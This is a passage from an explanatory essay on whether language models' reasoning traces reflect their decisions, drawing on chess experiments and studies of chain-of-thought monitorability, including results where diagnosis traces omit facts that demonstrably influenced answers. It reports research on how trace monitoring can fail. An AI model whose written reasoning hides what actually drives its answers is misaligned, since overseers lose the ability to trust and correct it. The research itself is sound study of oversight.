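Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, found that even irrelevant chess text can affect a choice. GPT-4.1 mini, a non-thinking model, explained its moves in endgame puzzles. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, then ranked every legal move in 50 of the puzzles, with or without an explanation in front of it. Each row is a different style of explanation, and each cell shows how often the correct move was in Qwen's top three:

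| Style | No explanation | Explanation with moves and squares removed | Explanation from a different puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 42% | 36% | 26% |
| Calculation | 40% | 42% | 22% |
| Teaching | 36% | 36% | 30% |

Explanations from the wrong puzzle made Qwen's ranking worse, and for the brief and calculation styles the drop was larger than chance would explain. Explanations from the right puzzle made no reliable difference once Parfenova had removed the moves and squares. With the full text, Qwen ranked GPT-4.1 mini's move first in 40% to 60% of cases, compared with 8% to 10% without it. It ranked the correct move no higher, so the useful information in the explanations was mostly which move GPT-4.1 mini had chosen.

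Parfenova's experiment shows how chess text affects a model that reads it. It can't show how GPT-4.1 mini chose its moves, and it doesn't involve a thinking model's trace. The four-in-a-row study described earlier provides more direct evidence because it removed branches from gpt-oss-120b's own traces. As its title indicates, it concluded that the planning is myopic, which would make the traces evidence of short-sighted planning.

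### Do hard positions force a model to use its trace?

One reply is that many of the unfaithful traces come from questions a model could answer without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that hard problems are different because a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. For a longer chain of steps, the model must use its written trace as working memory.

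Some of the chess results fit this argument. GPT-5, for example, evidently needed its longer trace to find a legal move in many of the positions with randomly placed pieces. But it may have needed only the extra computation that the tokens allowed, and not their content. An experimenter could test this by replacing the trace with the same number of meaningless tokens. If the model still finds a good move, the extra computation was enough.

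The argument also doesn't establish that everything relevant appears in the trace, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself acknowledges. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult prediction tasks, including medical diagnosis. They treated a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. Then they added or removed a single fact about the patient and calculated the smallest share of correct answers that must have depended on it:

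R = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) / success rate with the fact

If a model is right 60% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 45% when it doesn't, R is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. At least a quarter of its correct traces should then mention sex as a reason. If only 5% do, the traces score 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.2 out of 1. In the real diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either.

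Bürger and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace can be necessary at several levels. The trace may be necessary for the answer but not for the particular influence that someone wants to detect. The influence may also depend on the trace but be spread thinly across it, or it may require a long run of steps devoted to it. They expect traces to reveal influences that require such a run, but their experiments didn't reach that level.

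The same levels apply to chess. A model that receives only a list of moves may need its trace to work out where the pieces are, and then choose a move by recognising a pattern in a single pass. The trace would then be necessary for the move without being evidence of planning. If the model can find a combination only by working through ten plies in order, some of that work would have to appear in the trace. The best test positions are therefore ones where a model fails without a trace even though it has the full board and a list of legal moves. Planning in the trace is more likely in such positions, but confirming it would still require altering the lines of play in the trace.

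### When only a summary is visible

Many companies show users a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself, which makes even the first two claims harder to judge. A summary that leaves out false starts and repetition reads more like a plan than the original does, and it may omit the illegal move or misplaced piece that would have revealed faulty analysis. TsuGO faced this problem with Google's models.

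A summary of a trace is almost useless for testing the third claim. Experimenters need the original text to cut a trace at a chosen point or resume from an altered version, and they need the network's activations to use probes. That is why Boppana and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. The top eleven models in Game Arena's November 2026 chess standings all came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the causal evidence comes mostly from models that are not among the strongest players.

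Outside researchers can still give a closed model the same positions at different effort settings, or change a position to see whether the move and the summary change together. Those tests can show that thinking improves play, but not which written line, if any, determined a move. The companies that develop these models have the full traces and the activations, so they could run the decisive experiments.
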